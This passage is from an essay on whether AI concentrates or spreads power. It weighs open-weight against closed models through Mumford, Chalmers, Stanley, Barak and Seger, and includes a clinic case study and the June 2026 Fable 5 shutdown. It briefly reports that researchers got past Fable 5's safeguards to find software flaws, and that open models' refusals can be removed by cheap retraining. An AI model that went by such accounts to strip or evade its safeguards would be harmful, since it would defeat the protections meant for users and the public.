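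People have less choice when someone else makes the decision. The AI Now Institute describes cloud companies that automatically add AI features to business customers' software and raise the price. Crawford observes that workers can rarely opt out when their employer brings in an AI system. Often the people affected don't use the system at all, which is why the AI Now Institute says that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us".

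These are cases of compulsion, and many of the people affected, such as the job applicant whom the software rejected, got nothing in return. Mumford's idea of a bribe better describes the situation of people who choose to use chatbots, but they are also the people who can most easily stop.

### Chalmers's case against the tradition

Alex Chalmers attacks Mumford's whole tradition in *When Decentralization Fails* (2026), published by the Cosmos Institute, which also published the railway essay. He traces the tradition from nineteenth-century anarchists through Mumford to Ivan Illich, who proposed a speed limit of 15 miles an hour so that cars would not displace bicycles, and Murray Bookchin, who wanted citizens' assemblies to run towns. Chalmers finds their ideas in present-day groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. As he describes it, the movement wants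 to give authority to the communities that AI affects, replace corporate AI with small, community-owned models for particular tasks, and ban some systems altogether.

He argues that this programme inherits its faults from the earlier writers, who romanticised small communities as the natural human condition and had no safeguard against a well-organised minority that could end up speaking for everyone. Communities would also need somebody to pay for shared computing and settle disputes between them. He adds that people who believe human beings flourish once the megamachine is gone have no means of weighing the good that large models do, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

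Mumford is open to the charge of romanticism, because he left slaves out of his picture of the Athenian workshop and proposed no protection against bullies in small groups. The charge about benefits is less fair, since he did tell people to compare the gains with the losses, though he never explained how. AlphaFold is an odd example to use against small, task-specific models, because it does one kind of task and is far smaller than a frontier language model. Large general-purpose models would be a better example, since few communities could afford to train one.

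Chalmers would leave the big developers in place and surround them with institutions that can refuse what they offer. He takes part of this idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed in the nineteenth century that Americans belonged to many associations at once. No single association had authority over a person's whole life, so people could appeal from one to another.

The rest comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation for long periods without privatising them or handing them to the state. Where these arrangements lasted, the people who used the resource governed it and lived with the results. They noticed rule-breaking while they worked, and they had several ways of enforcing the rules in case one failed. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and a court that meets on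 Thursdays outside Valencia Cathedral settles disputes between communities.

For AI in cancer medicine, the equivalent would be rules made by cancer specialists, who learn what works by using the tools. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital could decline to buy the tools. Governments would handle problems too big for any profession, such as keeping the weights of frontier models secure.

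This fills a gap in Mumford's essay, which never said who would do the cutting back. But the analogy with irrigation is imperfect, because Ostrom's farmers suffered themselves if they managed the water badly, whereas if a doctor uses an AI tool that is wrong, the patient suffers. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that workers may call a technology unsafe because they fear for their jobs. Professional bodies are as open to capture as the community meetings that Chalmers distrusts.

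He admits that no number of these institutions can resolve the concentration of frontier AI in a handful of companies. A hospital could reject one company's model, but it would have to choose among the few others and would have little say in what any of them was for.

The AI Now Institute had published a good reply to part of this before he wrote. It argued in 2025 that the question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. People can accept that large models do a lot of good and still object to who controls them, as they can with a water supply. The institute also doubted that AI worked well or would have any profitable use soon. Its argument about power doesn't depend on those doubts, and if AI is more useful than the institute expected, control over it matters more.

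The AI Now Institute also welcomes antitrust action, such as the case in which the US government proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Antitrust action has little to do with small self-governing communities, but it could reduce the concentration that Chalmers leaves in place, if a court found that an AI developer had broken the law. A break-up would leave more companies competing, though each could keep its models as closed as before.

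## Whether open models make AI a democratic technology

Mumford asked why his age had surrendered so easily to "the controllers, the manipulators, the conditioners of an authoritarian technics". Many of the engineers who built computer networks in the following decades rejected central control, and partly for that reason they wrote technical standards that any manufacturer could follow and published software that anyone could copy and change. By the early 2000s they and their admirers had turned "openness" into a political ideal that they believed would flatten hierarchies and expose secrets. People who want AI companies to release their models' weights have inherited this ideal, along with the hope that a technology becomes democratic once everyone can get it.

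### Tanks and muskets

George Orwell argued that tanks favour despotism because they are complicated and expensive to make, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it reminded Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, of Orwell's tanks. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), he was less sure. In his worst case, a handful of companies control the language models that everybody uses. They can filter what people learn, watch what they ask and shut out customers they dislike, much as credit card companies already refuse some businesses. In his better case, people choose among many models, some small enough to run on a home computer, and reporters use them to search masses of government records.

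Stanley suggests three tests of whether AI is becoming a democratic or an authoritarian technology: whether training a good model still takes an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whether useful models run on local hardware, and whether open research stays healthy.

Orwell's comparison is about what a weapon costs to make, whereas Mumford cared more about who directs its use. Muskets were cheap, but soldiers in a drilled regiment fired them on command, and Mumford gave the drilled army as an example of authoritarian technics. A model that anyone can afford could likewise serve an employer's purposes rather than those of the workers who have to use it.

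In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), a later post in the same series, Stanley gives a good example of what openness allows. Users found that R1, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, avoided subjects that the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The American search company Perplexity then retrained the model to remove the censorship. Stanley doubts that such repairs are always thorough, especially if the developer left material out of the training data, but he argues that outsiders could not even attempt them with a closed model.

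Stanley draws on Orwell and Winner rather than Mumford. Two computer scientists make similar arguments, also without naming Mumford. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, recalls the "hardware hackers" of 1970s California in *All Watched Over*, a 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. Computers were then large machines from companies such as IBM, and much of the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. The hackers thought that small, cheap computers could free people, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI is moving the other way, because developers improve models by using more compute, data and power. Barak worries that concentrated power may be the "default path", though he insists that people can choose another.

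The personal computer is an ambiguous precedent for open models. It gave ordinary people their own machines, but they later found Facebook hard to leave. Owning a computer gives people less control when the service they want runs on someone else's.

Colin Raffel, in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, wants people to own the model too. Each person would have a local model tuned to their voice, tastes and way of working, and an employer could use it only by working with that person. He hopes this would raise people's value at work, whereas ordinary automation would divert their pay to AI companies. He admits that someone would have to prevent theft of the models. An employer might also require workers to hand over their models as a condition of the job.

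### How the tests stand

AI does best on Stanley's test of local hardware. Raffel points to Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that runs at a useful speed on a MacBook Pro. One widely used index rates the model about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model Anthropic released in September 2025. Narrower jobs can run on smaller hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

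The strongest open-weight models are much too big for a laptop. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. So the open models that are close to the frontier are not the ones that people can run locally. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three points below.

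The best open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of four months since the start of the year, using a different index. These figures compare public releases, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

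Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models that people use heavily. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The ranking leaves out everyone who goes directly to ChatGPT or a similar service, so it is weak evidence of which models the public uses.

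Open research appears to be catching up quickly, but what developers publish is less encouraging. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that open-source AI requires.

Open models look least democratic when judged by who can train them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) reported in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that well-funded private companies had trained all of the strongest and most popular open models. People were downloading one of Meta's Llama models six million times a month, compared with 29,000 times for OLMo 2, which was released with its data and code. Raffel worries that companies will become less willing to share their models as costs rise.

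### What the weights leave out

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, thinks that "open" AI has an undeserved reputation for decentralising power. In *Open Source* (2026), an interview for the AI Now Institute, she says that open-source software had exact licences and arguably did decentralise power, and that people now assume "open" AI does the same. But even the most open model needs huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and releasing it leaves the largest companies with their economies of scale, distribution networks and ability to set standards.

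She grants that an organisation may need to run an open model on its own premises to keep data confidential, and Signal uses a small open-source model to blur faces in photographs. But she disputes the claim about power in the industry as a whole, and the evidence on training supports her. Mumford also asked about the position of the person using the tool, and a downloaded model can make a real difference to that person even while the industry stays as concentrated as before.

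James Landay of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI objects to releasing a model's weights without its data and code. In the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls this "open distribution". People can run the model, but they can't see what its developer trained it on or study how that material shaped its cultural assumptions. If "open" only means "downloadable", he says, the world has swapped one set of closed laboratories for another, with the "same concentration of power" under a "different flag".

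Landay wants developers to release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least a full account of the data that others can audit. This would help researchers check a model, and most users would benefit only through the researchers' work. It would not give many people the means to build another model. A village carpenter could look at a loom and make a second one, but a university with complete instructions for a frontier model would still have to find the computing power to train it.

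Tan and colleagues call released weights "inert" until somebody supplies the computers to run them, adapts them to a task and keeps the system working. They compare an open model to a library with free books and a catalogue so vast that readers must hire a guide. A survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's report partly supports this. The most common complaint, from 27 per cent, was the cost of infrastructure or compute, and 24 per cent mentioned maintenance. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

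"Inert" is too strong, though, because people without the hardware can rent it. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, so a customer who has a dispute with one host can use the same model through another. Customers of a closed model can switch only between hosts its developer has licensed. Tan and colleagues reply that commercial hosting may not last and that access to a system is not the same as governing it. They want governments, universities and non-profit bodies to run and maintain models for the public. Such a service would be large and centralized, so it would have to be accountable to its users, like the water supply.

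### A clinic and its patient notes

Suppose that a clinic wants a model to summarise patient notes. It could subscribe to a closed model, run an open-weight model on its own machine, or join a federation of clinics that trains a small model for the purpose. The five questions give these answers:

| | Closed model by subscription | Open-weight model on the clinic's machine | Small model from a federation |
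|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Runs in a large company's data centres | Runs on one machine, though a large company trained it | Small, with copies at each clinic |
| **Direction** | The developer decides when the model changes | The clinic decides | The members decide together and can outvote any one clinic |
| **Purpose** | The developer's business aims shape the service | The clinic sets the task, but the developer chose the training | The members set both |
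| **Freedom to refuse or alter** | The clinic can change supplier but can't keep an old version | The clinic can alter the model, keep it or replace it | Much the same, if the federation's rules allow it |
| **Survival when the centre fails** | The service stops | The model keeps running without new versions | Each copy keeps running, but shared upkeep stops |

The subscription does worst on direction and survival. It may still produce the best summaries, which matters because a bad summary can harm a patient. Confidentiality doesn't clearly favor the clinic's own machine either. Closed services often comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, without extra work by the clinic, and promise not to keep the customer's data. But the supplier sets those terms and can change them for a new model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention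 of customer data so it could study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A clinic that processes the notes in its own building doesn't depend on such a promise, but it is responsible for securing the machine.

The open-weight model and the federation's model differ most in who decides their purpose. A clinic that downloads an open-weight model has no part in the choices made in training it and usually can't inspect them. The federation could make those choices itself, but it would face the problems Chalmers raised about who pays and who settles disputes. Because of the cost of training a language model from scratch, it would probably adapt an open-weight model with the clinics' own notes, so it too would depend on a large developer, though less directly.

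A federation could reduce that dependence by starting from a model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and code. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Its task is narrower than summarising medical notes, but its work shows that a small organisation can set a model's purpose and the terms for its data.

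The choice of model doesn't determine who gives the orders inside the clinic. A manager can impose any of the three on the doctors, and patients may never learn that a model has read their notes. Independence from a distant ruler doesn't change the relations between people in the clinic, just as it didn't in the Athenian workshop.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, customers of a closed model lost access to it overnight. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order on 12 June to cut off both models from every foreign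 national, including those it employed.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

If customers had been able to download Fable 5, the order could have stopped Anthropic from supplying more copies, but not switched off those already running. The government could have banned Americans from using them, but it would have had to enforce the ban user by user, and it would have had even less power abroad. Melious' *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch* makes this case for open-weight models. The company sells access to such models from European servers, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but it concedes that export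 rules can still apply to weights at their source.

The practical harm to a clinic would probably have been small. Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could return to what they had used the week before. Nobody offered Fable 5 for download, so the alternative was a weaker open-weight model. The episode is better evidence about authority than about practical harm. Mumford thought that no visible person gave the orders in a modern system, but here a government department gave one, and a company that disagreed obeyed at once.

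American firms responded by rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor (Tom's Hardware). The European Commission had already proposed a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years (Fortune, 2026). Extra data centres would help in a similar emergency only if Europeans had a good model to run in them, and the best ones they could download were Chinese.

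### Weights that nobody can recall

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to every copy of the model. That control is also the strongest argument for keeping dangerous models closed. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can withdraw or repair the model for everyone, which is impossible once other people have copied the weights. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and it now blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

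People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. They can leave out the classifiers, and retraining the model to stop refusing requests takes little data and compute. Raffel, who favours open models, says free tools have made this easy. Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital policy research at the British think tank Demos, says in a Carnegie Council podcast that many of the harms require only the weights, while many of the benefits, such as understanding how a model came to behave as it does, also require the code and documentation. She also doubts that openness will make AI safer the way it has made software safer, because a programmer can usually fix a bug once somebody reports it, but nobody knows how to fix many of the faults in AI models.

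Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026) recounts a debate between Metta Spencer and Brian von Herzen, who wanted communities to have local models for their own defence. He pointed out that many graduate students understand the physics of a nuclear bomb, yet strong safeguards have kept such weapons from spreading widely. Spencer replied that heavy restrictions on fissile material, not secrecy, keep high school students from building bombs. Released weights have no such scarce ingredient. She added that a model in the town library would not stop an engineered virus from spreading.

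Her comparison omits the materials, equipment and skill needed to make a virus, some of which governments can control. It fits cyberattacks better, because an attacker needs little more than a computer. Britain's AI Security Institute put the delay before open-weight models catch up there at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. If those lags hold, defenders have about half a year to prepare for open-weight models that can do what the best closed models do today.

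The objection is also democratic, since Mumford gave final authority to the whole community. A company that releases dangerous model weights makes an irreversible decision for billions of people who had no say in it.

### Liberty and the choice of what to release

Barak accepts that the risks are real but distrusts the conclusion that only a government or a careful laboratory should hold advanced AI. He argues that governments have often used threats, some of them genuine, to take away freedom. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy years, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. In hindsight, Barak says, the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. He wants people to invest in safeguards and to test both the dangers and the remedies, and he thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence.

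This is a good reason to demand evidence before restricting a model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report, so the June order kept very little from attackers. But Barak's examples are policies that a country could later reverse, while nobody can reverse the release of weights. A mistake that helped someone start a pandemic would also be far worse than one that exposed a few bugs. Concentrated power may be hard to reverse too, so neither risk settles the matter alone. Barak's principle rules out a monopoly without requiring every developer to publish every model.

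Seger thinks the choice between open and closed models is largely a false one. Developers can grant many degrees of access. They can keep frontier models closed while releasing weaker ones, or hold a model back while they study its effects and open it later. On this view the clinic could have its open-weight model, since summarising notes doesn't require the abilities that worry Spencer. The conflict is sharper for a hospital that wants a frontier model to find weaknesses in its own network, because an attacker could use the same model to break in.

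For such cases, Seger suggests letting outsiders adapt or study a model through the developer's service without giving them the weights. The hospital would then be more able to alter the model, but an order like the one in June would still cut off the adapted version.

She also distinguishes four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about how to govern it. Releasing weights mainly serves development. She considers governance the most important, because most people will never modify a model but many will live with the results. Shared governance would include deciding which models are too dangerous to release. At the time of the interview, she said, the EU's rules still left that decision to individual developers.
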